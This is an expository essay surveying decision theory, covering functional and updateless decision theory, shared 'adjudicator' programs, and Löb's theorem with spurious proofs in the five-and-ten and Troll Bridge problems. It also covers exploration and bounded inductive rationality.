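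Requiring equal outputs on every input is closer to what defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) have in mind. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares treat separate implementations of one mathematical function as having the same results for logical reasons, not causal ones. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek also represents a decision algorithm as a function that gives each option a value in each situation. A program that doubled all those values would always choose the same option, but strictly it would compute a different function. Kocurek notes that some purposes may call for a finer notion of an algorithm, on which several algorithms can compute the same function.

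No general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they agree on all inputs, but a line of algebra shows that Doubler and Halver do. Subtractor fails the test because it cooperates when the payoffs are 10 for mutual cooperation and 7 for mutual defection, and Doubler doesn't. So Alice should defect against Subtractor at payoffs of 3 and 1 because of what it would do at 10 and 7, even though nobody is playing that game.

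If she compares outputs only on the problem at hand, Subtractor passes, but so does a program that consists of the single instruction "cooperate". That program always cooperates, so Doubler would get 4 by defecting against it. Counting it as the same agent as Doubler repeats the mistake of thinking that a green calculator in Paris would have meant a green one in Tokyo.

Alice also can't apply this test until she knows what Doubler returns. One critic of FDT describes a twin whose psychology matches the agent's right up to the game, and who then defects. Given that the twin defects, the agent does better by defecting. But then their outputs match, so they count as the same agent and she should cooperate. If she cooperates, their outputs no longer match, so she should defect.

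One possible approach, based on Soares's idea of a short calculation that many people share, is to compare only the part of each program that handles the present problem. This excludes the program that always cooperates. But even within that part, Doubler multiplies and Subtractor subtracts, so someone must still decide whether those are the same calculation.

Another difficulty, which Schwarz raises in *On Functional Decision Theory*, is whether an agent who supposes that her algorithm had a different output on one problem may hold its outputs on other problems fixed. Doubler considers only the ratio of the two payoffs, so its rule treats a game with payoffs of 3 and 1 the same as one with payoffs of 6 and 2. If Alice supposes that Doubler defects in both, her verdict on the small game will include what Doubler would gain or lose in the large one. She might then choose a move in the small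 game because of its advantages in the large one.

### Being partly the same

Perhaps sameness comes in degrees. Against a fixed opponent, cooperating earns Alice 1 point less than defecting. If the opponent switches from defecting to cooperating, she gains 3 points whichever move she makes. So if *s* is the probability that the opponent's move would change with hers, cooperating is better when 3*s* > 1, or when *s* is above one third.

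The hard part is finding *s*. Suppose she counts how often Doubler and Subtractor agree. In the 45 games where the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection are different whole numbers from 1 to 10, the programs make the same move 32 times, or 71 per cent, which favors cooperating. With whole numbers from 10 to 20, they agree in 11 of 55 games, or 20 per cent, which favors defecting. The game with payoffs of 3 and 1 gives her no basis for choosing between the two samples.

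Agreement can also be a coincidence. Two unrelated programs that each cooperate in 80 per cent of games will agree in 68 per cent of them by chance.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes predictors that have very little in common with the agent. One might know only that she is Scottish and that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem. It isn't running anything like her algorithm, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill objects that the case for taking one box didn't seem to depend on how the predictor worked. Several of his readers were willing to take both boxes here, since an agent's choice doesn't change her nationality.

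Demski suggests there may be a weak connection. Suppose 10 per cent of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this is why both they and the agent take two boxes. If she had taken one box, perhaps those Scots would have too. That change may still be too small to affect the forecast. If 60 per cent of Scots take one box, and 70 per cent would have done so had she taken one, a predictor that goes by the majority makes the same forecast either way.

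MacAskill also thinks it implausible that making a physical process very slightly more like a predictor could change the right answer from two boxes to one. But under any rule that picks the best option, a tiny change can sometimes alter the choice. As one reader pointed out, if one hotel's price rises a penny at a time, a traveller will at some point book the other hotel. When *s* is close to one third, Alice's two moves are worth almost the same, so it hardly matters which one the rule picks. The objection is stronger against all-or-nothing tests, because changing one line of code can then make a difference of 2 points.

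### The two calculators

All these tests assume that somebody can say which program a physical object is running. MacAskill denies that any physical fact settles this. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. Given 6288 + 1048, the foreign calculator shows −7336.

If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people in that country write positive numbers with a minus sign, it runs the same algorithm in a different notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and no deeper fact about whether they run the same algorithm. The same would be true of an agent and a simulation of her, so whether she should take one box would depend on an arbitrary choice about how to read the simulation's output.

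The best reply is that the agent only needs to know which output of one algorithm corresponds to which output of the other, so the two algorithms don't have to be the same. The decision problem makes clear which outputs matter. One reader imagines a simulation that returns "une boîte" where the agent would say "one box". The predictor fills the opaque box if the simulation returns "une boîte", so the agent can compare getting that result with getting "deux boîtes". The simulation may also run faster than the agent or use more power, but these differences would matter only if the payoffs depended on them.

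The reply also applies to the calculators. Suppose someone has wired the foreign calculator to a door that opens when the display shows −7336. A person who has seen 7336 on the ordinary calculator can work out that the door will open without learning what the minus sign means.

Another defender of FDT turns this into a test of whether knowing one program's output helps to work out the other's. In his example, twins play a Prisoner's Dilemma, one in a red room and the other in a blue room. Their programs are written in two languages that differ only in having capital and small letters swapped. The first twin supposes that her program cooperates. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the record of that computation gives another valid computation, so her program would also cooperate in the blue room. Translating the program into the other language never changes what it does, so her twin cooperates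 too. The same steps show that if she defects, so does her twin. She therefore cooperates, without having to decide whether the two programs are really the same.

MacAskill's further objection is harder to answer. On most accounts of physical computation, an object runs an algorithm if some mapping matches the object's states to the algorithm's steps. So many mappings are possible that one object may run many algorithms at once. If some process underlying the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, then supposing that the algorithm gave a different output would mean supposing a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with her boxes.

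A test of whether knowing one output helps someone work out the other would exclude many of these accidental matches. Somebody would have to know both her reasoning and last year's share prices already to build a mapping between them, so learning her decision would reveal nothing new about the prices. But the relation between two computations would then depend on what the person reasoning about them knows and can prove, which concedes much of MacAskill's point.

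Demski accepts some of this. Bayesians already regard the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective, and he suggests treating claims about what follows from an algorithm's output the same way. He also admits that less indeterminacy is better, and that a successful account shouldn't connect the agent's choice to the economy.

The test can also include too much. In the smoking lesion case, learning that she will smoke gives an agent evidence about whether she has the lesion, and defenders of FDT want her to ignore this evidence. So the inference from one output to another has to go through the computation itself, as it does in the proof about the twins. That proof works because one program is an exact translation of the other, and nobody has a comparable proof for two brothers who think alike.

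### People without source code

The proof about the twins also needs the text of the programs. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai notes that UDT assumes the agent has her own source code and her inputs as strings of symbols, so how her decision relates to someone else's is a well-defined mathematical question. Humans have neither, and Dai lists how they should reason about such correlations as an open problem.

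Kocurek agrees that most agents can't inspect how they make decisions, with exceptions such as a person who learns her algorithm through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, and artificial agents that can read their own code. For everyone else, he suggests understanding "my decision algorithm" as a description, meaning whichever algorithm the agent uses, and not as a name for one particular function. An agent who wonders what would happen if her algorithm returned "one box" is then considering an ordinary possibility, since she might have used a different algorithm. Schwarz makes a similar suggestion in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asking why the agent shouldn't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box.

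This lets a person begin reasoning without her source code, but she still has to judge whose choices would have changed with hers. Suppose Alice plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with Bob, an old friend. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that his choice would change with hers, cooperating is worth half a point more than defecting. If she thinks the chance is 25 per cent, it is worth a quarter of a point less. The theory converts her estimate into a choice but gives no method for making the estimate. She could look up how often pairs of friends have made the same move, but they may do so because they grew up together rather than because one calculation determines both their choices.

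Agents can also do worse when they can't tell which others are the same as them. Another problem on Dai's list has a population made up mostly of agents who follow UDT or something like it, with a few CDT agents among them. The agents can't tell who is which, and they are paired at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose 10 per cent are CDT agents. If the UDT agents cooperate, they average 2.7 points, while the CDT agents average 3.7 by defecting. The UDT agents still do better than if they all defected, which would give everyone 1 point. On these payoffs, they should cooperate as long as CDT agents make up less than two thirds of the population, and throughout that range the CDT agents average one point more than they do. Dai asks what this implies but doesn't answer.

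### Building a shared decision-maker

Replies to Soares and Ngo suggest another approach. Two parties can use what they know in common to build a small decision-maker, which the replies call an *adjudicator*, and each can give it some influence over what they do. They then don't have to find out whether they are already the same agent.

Soares's account leaves open how much a decision algorithm should know when it chooses a policy, and the reply to him starts from this question. Parties with different information won't share an algorithm that knows too much, while an algorithm that knows too little may run out of time or memory before it reaches a decision. The right amount differs for each group of parties, so the reply sets the algorithm's knowledge to the group's common knowledge, which is what each party knows, knows that the others know, and so on.

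Let A be Alice's whole way of deciding, including everything she knows, and let C be the adjudicator. When Alice gives C influence, she makes it true that

A = P(C),

where P is the arrangement that turns C's output into her action. P might be "do whatever C returns" or "do whatever C returns if less than $1,000 is at stake". Bob has an arrangement Q of his own, so B = Q(C).

Now they play the Prisoner's Dilemma. C contains the payoffs and a description of both arrangements, and it returns a move for each player who has agreed to follow it. A player who hasn't agreed defects.

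| Alice | Bob | What C returns | Points for Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows C | Follows C | Cooperate for both | 3, 3 |
| Follows C | Ignores C | Defect for Alice | 1, 1 |
| Ignores C | Follows C | Defect for Bob | 1, 1 |
| Ignores C | Ignores C | Nothing | 1, 1 |

Following C never lowers Alice's score here, and it raises her score by 2 points if Bob follows it too. She doesn't have to understand the rest of Bob's mind, including how he plays other games, as long as C is part of how he plays this one.

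The arrangement protects Alice only if C knows P and Q. If Bob could appear to follow C and then defect, he would get 4 and Alice would get 0. Alice therefore has to commit to the truth of the equation A = P(C), because a promise to consider C's advice isn't enough. C must also know about P without relying on anything only one player has seen. Otherwise, the instances of C in Alice's and Bob's heads could receive different information and return incompatible moves.

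If it is uncertain whether a player who appears to follow C really does, C can use the probability *r* that she does. A genuine follower gets 3*r* on average if C returns "cooperate" to everyone who appears to follow it, and 1 if it returns "defect". C should therefore return "cooperate" if *r* is above one third, although impostors will then do better than genuine followers, as in Dai's problem about the mixed population.

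The two instances of C don't have to be identical. Alice and Bob could each write a small program designed to recognise and cooperate with the other's, as two FairBots can. The question of sameness remains, but comparing two short programs whose designers wanted them to match is easier than comparing two whole people.

According to the reply to Ngo, Alice now tries to influence Bob through C rather than by predicting how he will respond to her. The arrangement P gives C a reason to choose one move for Bob over another. Alice can abuse this in chicken by choosing the arrangement "go straight whatever C returns", because C would then have Bob swerve. If Bob chooses the same arrangement, they crash.

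A related comment argues that agents could prevent commitment races by agreeing to follow contracts whose results nobody has computed yet. This should work if both players commit to following a contract C before either knows what it will return. But nothing in the construction makes them commit that early, and a player who expects to win a race has a reason not to.

### Forgetting a fact

An adjudicator can also connect one person's choices across different situations. In counterfactual mugging, the agent who sees tails and the agent she would have been if she had seen heads share roughly what she knew before the toss, which includes the odds but not the result. One comment calls an agent built from this shared knowledge the *updateless core* of the variants that follow it. The core picks the policy of paying on tails, and the agent who sees tails carries it out. In these terms, UDT is the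 case in which the adjudicator is an idealised past self whose policy covers every later situation.

Setting a fact aside when making a decision amounts to following a different agent who doesn't know it. For example, an agent who knows that the trillionth digit of pi is even, but decides as if she didn't, works out what someone without that knowledge would decide and does the same.

There are many such agents, and they don't all agree. One has never computed the digit, so she would agree to pay Omega if it is even. Another did a quick calculation that came out even, so she gives odd a probability of only 0.5%, too low for paying to be worthwhile. "Forget the digit" doesn't specify which of them to follow. One comment therefore describes an updateless agent as choosing *whose* decision to follow, for reasons other than what that decision is.

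The same idea gives a person who knows the digit is even an indirect reason to consider someone who thinks it is odd. She has no direct reason, since she knows that person is wrong. But an agent who doesn't know the digit has to take both of them seriously, so if she gives weight to that agent, she also gives some weight to the person who thinks the digit is odd. One comment imagines the three of them negotiating a joint policy.

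How much to forget is still a matter of judgement, as it was when an early inductor chose the policy. An agent that forgets too much may not remember enough about the world to have recognisable preferences about it.

### Why one's past self and not the Buddha?

An updateless agent choosing whom to follow needs a reason to choose her past self, and Ngo doubts that she has to choose it. He thinks the past self is only the clearest *Schelling point*, an option people can settle on without communicating because each expects the others to settle on it. As an alternative, he imagines obeying every commitment the Buddha would have made on his behalf if someone had told the Buddha about Ngo's situation.

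Ngo sees drawbacks and benefits in following the Buddha rather than his past self. Copies of himself who had never thought of following the Buddha would be harder to cooperate with, since "past Richard" is a more obvious choice for them to coordinate on. The Buddha might also make commitments that served the Buddha's interests and not Ngo's. But strangers might also settle on the Buddha, which is much less likely with a younger Ngo.

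He then applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player has a list of agents that includes both players' past selves and the Buddha, and commits to following one of them. Alice estimates whom Bob would follow given each choice she might make. Suppose the Buddha would cooperate and both past selves would defect. If Alice thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Bob follows the Buddha when she does, her expected score from following the Buddha is 1.8 points. If she thinks the chance falls to 10 per cent when she follows her past self, her expected score from that choice is 1.3, so she follows the Buddha.

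Ngo says this differs from estimating Bob's move given each of her own because it may be easier to judge how two people's broad commitments are related than how their particular moves are. Two Buddhists who have never met can guess a good deal about each other's principles, even if neither could predict the other's next move in an unfamiliar game.

The past self does have two advantages over the Buddha. Everyone the agent might have become shares it, so her variants don't have to find a meeting point, and the past self usually wants roughly what she wants. These are good reasons to use it to coordinate with her own variants, but they don't give it authority over her or help much when she has to coordinate with someone else.

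They also don't explain why an agent who has seen tails should follow an updateless core whose policy is to pay. If she uses everything she knows to decide whether to let the core influence her, she will refuse. The idea of a shared agent shows how her choice could fit with those of her variants, but it presupposes that she is willing to take part.

Much of the proposal is still informal. Nobody has given a general rule for turning two parties' common knowledge into a program C, or for checking whether A = P(C) holds for a person. It is also unclear how C could learn P without observing it, or what C should maximise when Alice and Bob want different things. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, C can pick mutual cooperation, but in the game of chicken it would have to decide who swerves.

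According to the reply to Ngo, it is hard to argue clearly that any particular good result will follow once agents can choose among programs that reason about one another. The firmest results concern programs like FairBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ngo wonders whether anyone can find other toy problems where these ideas can be made exact, and suspects that the full problem may be as hard as politics and sociology.

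## Reasoning about one's own decision without contradiction

Even an agent that knows which computations count as S still has to work out what would follow if S returned Y. But S is a fixed program that returns only one output on a given input, so for every other output the agent is reasoning from a false assumption.

In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. For example, "if 7 is even, then Paris is in Japan" counts as true. An agent that compares its options using sentences of this form can make serious mistakes.

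Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always returns "Low". The environment pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". Suppose someone looks for the program's best option by finding the highest payoff they can prove. The program never returns "Medium", so they can prove "if the program returns 'Medium', the payoff is 3" and may therefore recommend "Medium".

### An agent that acts on proofs

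Slepnev published a model of UDT in 2011 that makes the problem precise. The agent A and its environment U are both programs, and the agent has the source code of both. For each action *a*, it searches for a proof of a statement of the form

A = *a* → U = *u*,

where the arrow means "if … then" and *u* is a payoff. It then takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Since a search for proofs might never end, the model gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement has a proof.

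This design avoids some of the difficulty of deciding which computations count as the same agent. If the environment contains a copy of the agent in an unfamiliar form, any proof about the payoffs has to take the copy into account, so the agent needs no separate method for finding it.

Soares and Fallenstein show how this works in a case of blackmail. A researcher who has the agent's source code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. In their version of the algorithm, the agent starts with the best outcome, losing nothing, and checks whether either action provably leads to it. Paying doesn't, because the researcher would foresee the payment and release the virus. He would also foresee a refusal and not release it, so the agent can prove that refusing leads to the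 best outcome, and it refuses.

### Löb's theorem

The model breaks down when the agent can prove too much about itself, and the reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "PA proves φ". Löb's theorem says that

if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ,

where ⊢ also means "proves". In words, if PA can prove that a proof of φ would make φ true, then PA can prove φ itself.

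Anyone who trusts PA believes that whatever PA proves is true, so they accept □φ → φ for every statement φ. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ. For example, if φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA never proves 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

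Proving a statement usually doesn't affect whether it is true. But if an agent acts on proofs, a proof that it will take some action can cause it to take that action.

### Taking $5 instead of $10

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it receives the value of the bill it takes. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

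One would expect the search to fail. But let φ be the statement

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

1. Suppose that PA proves φ.
2. The agent's search then turns up a proof that $5 leads to 5 and $10 leads to 0. The agent takes the $5, so A = 5.
3. The environment pays the value of the bill, so U = 5. This makes the first half of φ true.
4. Since A = 5, the statement "A = 10" is false. "A = 10 → U = 0" is therefore true, and so is the whole of φ.
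5. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the two programs' source code, so PA can reproduce them. PA therefore proves □φ → φ.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid, and the agent believes nothing false. "If A = 10, then U = 0" is true of this agent because it never takes the $10. The design is flawed because it has the agent treat that sentence as if it meant that taking the $10 *would* pay nothing. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Searching longer doesn't help, since the agent fails only if it searches long enough to find the proof.

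### Choosing which payoffs to test first

Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly in their example, because the agent needs a proof to take the $5 but takes the $10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proofs about what taking each bill leads to, and take the one with the better proven outcome. Its choice would then depend on the order in which it searches for proofs.

If the agent tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because a very short proof shows that taking the $10 bill pays 10. This doesn't work in general, since spurious proofs can be short too. Suppose the environment does a million steps of pointless arithmetic before paying out. A legitimate proof has to account for all that arithmetic, while a spurious one can skip most of it, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

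*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out what happens when the agent knows its own search order. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, every payoff for that action is provable, so the agent records whichever payoff it tested first. Otherwise it records the true payoff.

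His theorem gives these results for the five-and-ten problem, if the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10 and the agent takes the $10 in a tie.

| First payoff tested for the $5 | First payoff tested for the $10 | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 5 or 10 | 0 | $5 |
| Any | 5 or 10 | $10 |

In the middle row, suppose PA proves that the agent won't take the $10. The agent then records 0 for the $10 and at least 5 for the $5, so it takes the $5. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove that the agent won't take the $10.

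This argument fails if the agent tests 10 first for the $10 bill. A proof that it won't take the $10 bill would lead it to record 10 for that action and take the bill, so PA would have proved something false. Benson-Tilsen shows that testing the highest possible payoff first for every action is the only way an agent that knows only its possible actions and payoffs can guarantee the best result.

He assumes that PA proves only true statements, that the agent has a halting oracle, and that the payoff depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem meets the last assumption if the predictor runs the agent's program, but a problem whose predictor reacts to the agent's reasons does not.

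Soares and Fallenstein's version of UDT also starts with the best outcome, so it escapes spurious proofs about its own choices. Starting there doesn't help it advise the program that always returns "Low". That program ignores the advice, so a proof that it won't return "Medium" stays valid whatever UDT recommends.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov had already suggested a more direct repair. The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. People who work on UDT call this playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule.

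As long as PA proves only true statements, the agent never has to carry out this threat. Suppose PA proved the spurious claim "A = 10 → U = 0". It also proves "A = 10 → U = 10", so it would prove that A isn't 10. The agent would find that proof and take the $10, making its conclusion false. So PA doesn't prove the spurious claim, and the agent finds only the true payoffs. Testing the highest payoff first has the same effect, which is why Benson-Tilsen describes playing chicken as "the only way to win".

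He isn't happy with the rule, though, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge on purpose. He doesn't know whether a UDT agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule also requires the agent to do something terrible, such as jumping off a cliff, if it ever proves that it won't. This is safe only if PA is sound, and PA can't prove its own soundness.

An agent could also learn about its choice from someone else. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a predictor that announces what the agent will do. If the agent always does the opposite of what it hears, no announcement made to it can be accurate. If it would act as announced for several different announcements, the predictor can steer it by choosing which one to make. The agent can decide how much steering to allow by choosing in advance how to respond to each announcement. The chicken rule amounts to doing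 the opposite of whatever PA proves the agent will do.

### Stronger proof systems

Even without spurious proofs, an agent may miss a good option because PA can't prove that it is good. Suppose a red box pays $10 if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise, while a blue box always pays $5. The red box is better, but an agent that relies on PA alone can't prove it and takes the blue one. If the agent also has the axiom "PA is consistent", it takes the red box.

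Fallenstein developed this idea in *modal UDT*. "Modal" refers to provability logic, a formal language with a symbol for "provable" that can be used to calculate what these agents do. A modal UDT agent starts with the best outcome and takes the first action that provably leads to it. Fallenstein showed that for every decision problem in this language, some additional axiom allows the agent to do as well as possible. An axiom that rules out contradictions in PA and in a long enough series of stronger systems is always enough.

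*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares modal UDT with any other decision theory written in the same language. Modal UDT does at least as well as the other theory if modal UDT's proof system can prove which action the other theory would take and the resulting outcome. As in Benson-Tilsen's theorem, the outcome must depend only on the action, but here that fact must also be provable.

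This result is strong, but it requires someone to supply the right axiom from outside the problem. It also doesn't extend to predictors that search for proofs about the agent instead of running it. Once those predictors are included, there is a pair of problems such that no modal decision theory does best on both.

The agent's method of choosing also differs from the theorem's standard for evaluating the choice. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that modal UDT chooses by working out what would follow if *it* took another action, whereas the theorem is about whether *another agent* would have done better. The two questions can have different answers when someone in the environment cares why the agent acts.

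### The troll under the bridge

Troll Bridge is a problem of this kind. Demski's post *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the simplest version, a reason is dumb if it comes from inconsistent logic.

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses and PA is consistent | 10 |
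| The agent stays where it is | 0 |
| The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent | −10 |

The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff, and stays where it is if there is a tie. Let ψ be "if the agent crosses, U = −10". The following argument takes place within PA.

1. Suppose that PA proves ψ and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent can easily prove that staying pays 0. It crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays more, which means 10.
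3. PA therefore proves both that crossing pays −10 and that crossing pays 10, from which it follows that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent acts on its proof that crossing pays 10, and PA can verify this, so PA also proves that the agent does cross. PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, so U = −10.
5. A proof of ψ would therefore make ψ true. PA has just proved this, so by Löb's theorem PA proves ψ.

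The agent concludes that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, so it doesn't cross. If PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the agent could have crossed safely.

With the extra axiom that PA is consistent, the agent can prove that crossing yields 10, which gets it past this particular troll. But the troll can then check the consistency of the stronger proof system instead, and the same argument applies.

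The chicken rule doesn't help either. Consider an agent that gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and takes any action to which it gives probability zero. Otherwise it maximises expected utility, and it stays where it is in a tie. This troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the probability-zero rule. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses anyway. Crossing had an expected utility of −10, so the agent must have crossed because of the rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Again, a proof that crossing is bad would make crossing bad, so by Löb's theorem, PA does prove it.

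Demski calls this a catch-22, since the agent needs the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the troll can exploit that rule. A reader objected that the argument depends on the agent's default and fails if the agent crosses when it has no better option. Demski replied that one can then change the troll to also punish crossing by default.

### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

Demski doesn't fault the proof-based agent for not crossing the bridge, since it acts only on proofs and can't prove that its own logic is consistent. He objects to its reasoning, because it is certain that crossing would lead to disaster when it should be unsure, and because it reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

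Refusing to cross is harder to justify for an agent that uses probabilities. If it gave the bridge a 99 per cent chance of holding, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, compared with 0 for staying. If the loss were a millionth instead of 10, crossing would be the better bet as long as the chance of success was above about one in ten million. But the agent would still refuse, because it gives disaster a probability of 1, and the proof doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

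One of Demski's readers thought the agent's refusal to cross was perfectly reasonable. The reader argued that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and has therefore in effect proved that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the agent should not cross.

Demski answered with a chess example. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, and that she should therefore not make the move. This seems backwards, since she should work out where the move leads before inferring from it how well she plays.

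The reader pointed out that if a player's skill varies from day to day, a bad-looking move can be a sign that her next moves will be bad. Demski conceded this, but maintained that the inference makes no sense if the move looks bad *only* because of that inference. He thought the proof-based agent might avoid this error, but the agent that uses probabilities seemed to him to be reasoning in a circle.

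Another reader suggested that the agent's conclusion is correct for an observer who knows the agent's code. Such an observer, seeing the agent start to cross, should expect an explosion, because that code crosses only when something has gone wrong. But the agent, while deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause.

I think the distinction in *Third-person counterfactuals* explains much of this disagreement.

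That agent's claim about itself is true, since a program with its code never crosses safely. But a program that crossed every time would get 10 from the first troll. If the test is whether another agent would have done better, refusing is a mistake. The theorems in favour of modal UDT use that test.

Some readers wanted the agent to stop thinking before it reaches the fatal proof, or to find the proof and then forget it. Demski replied that the proof is short, so an agent that stops early enough to miss it will also act on many other half-formed ideas. Forgetting can also harm the agent. Suppose Omega punishes an agent for failing to do some task, but only if the agent has ever realised that Omega will do this. An agent that realises this and then forgets will neglect the task and be punished. The agent also needs to know when to stop thinking in Agent Simulates Predictor, and nobody has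 a general rule for this.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that an agent's expectations about what an action *would* bring should equal its expectations *given* that it takes the action, because otherwise someone can sell it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. This favours EDT, but he also calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning", because EDT agents do something silly there. In replies on *Troll Bridge*, he proposes that agents learn from experience what their actions lead to, and keep those expectations even where a proof contradicts them. An agent that had often crossed similar bridges safely would then cross this one. However, it would have to disregard some valid proofs, and one reader worried about what else such an agent might disregard.

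### Actions with probability zero

Probabilities remove some of the difficulties that Löb's theorem causes. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that an obstacle to trusting one's successors applies only to agents that need proofs. But an agent still can't use probabilities to work out what to expect from an action it knows it won't take.

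To find the probability of an outcome given an action, an EDT agent divides the probability that both occur by the probability of the action. If it is certain that it won't take the action, it divides zero by zero, so the action's expected utility is undefined. This is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which requires the agent to be certain of every logical truth, because such an agent also knows what it will do if it knows its own source code.

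A little uncertainty makes the division possible but doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Suppose the path on the right leads to $10 and the path on the left to $5. The agent is almost certain to go left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would cost it $100 in other ways. It therefore expects to lose $90 given that it goes right, and to gain $5 given that it goes left. It goes left every time, so it never learns that it could have gone right undamaged and received $10. Demski and Garrabrant say that if this reasoning is *why* the agent always goes left, something has gone wrong.

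One can adapt the chicken rule by having the agent take any action whose probability falls to zero, or below some small number. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for probabilities over logical theories, the version that uses zero might only force an action's probability to be infinitesimal, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. A simpler method is to have the agent occasionally take a random action. This is called epsilon-exploration, after the Greek letter for the small chance of exploring.

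Exploration ensures that the agent sometimes takes the $10 and sees what it pays. This works only if the agent faces similar problems many times and can't tell when it is about to explore. An agent that can tell could treat exploring as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Exploration also makes the agent sometimes choose the worse option. An agent that picks a bill at random in one round out of 100 loses an average of 2.5 cents a round in the five-and-ten problem. If one of its two options is fatal, it will probably die within about 140 rounds.

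Exploring can also mislead the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code and hires only people who wouldn't steal. Suppose the job pays $1,000 and the goods are worth $300. If she steals only when exploring, the interviewer may overlook it as a rare accident. She then collects $1,300 and concludes that she should steal. But if she makes a habit of it, the interviewer won't hire her and she gets nothing. Exploring misled her because it only tested thefts that the interviewer couldn't predict.

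In a version of Troll Bridge for agents that explore, the troll counts exploring as a dumb reason to cross and blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random, so exploring produces only evidence against crossing. Demski claims, without giving the derivation, that even a logical inductor that has crossed safely many times for good reasons will eventually find the proof and stop crossing. An agent that learns only from rewards, and never reasons about proofs, can avoid this problem if it is optimistic enough to cross from the start.

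### Learning which promises to believe

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the question of what reward an untaken action would have given, and they drop logical omniscience, the assumption that a rational agent knows every logical truth. To illustrate the trouble with that assumption, they offer an agent two options. The first gives a certain reward of ½. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

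An omniscient agent that always takes the better option can't exist here. If it knows it will take the certain ½, the other option is worth 1, so it should take the other option. If it knows it will take the other option, that option is worth 0, so it should take the ½.

Their agent faces a long series of decision problems, with rewards between 0 and 1. In each round, it chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which gives a recommended option and a promised reward. They call the agent a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions.

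- **It doesn't overestimate.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- **It rejects hypotheses only for good reason.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. In those tests, the total of rewards minus promises must fall without limit.

One hypothesis recommends the certain option and predicts a reward of ½. The agent always gets ½ when it follows this hypothesis, so it can reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. After that, the agent's estimates are at least ½. Since the agent doesn't overestimate its rewards, they must be at least ½ on average. The other option gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent comes to take the certain option almost every time.

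The same reasoning solves a repeated five-and-ten problem in which the $10 bill is worth 1 and the $5 bill is worth ½. The agent receives 1 whenever it follows the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1", so it can't keep rejecting that hypothesis. A proof that taking the $10 yields 0 doesn't count as a test. The agent also learns to cross the bridge if the troll checks only whether PA is consistent. A troll that blew up the bridge during every test would still defeat the agent.

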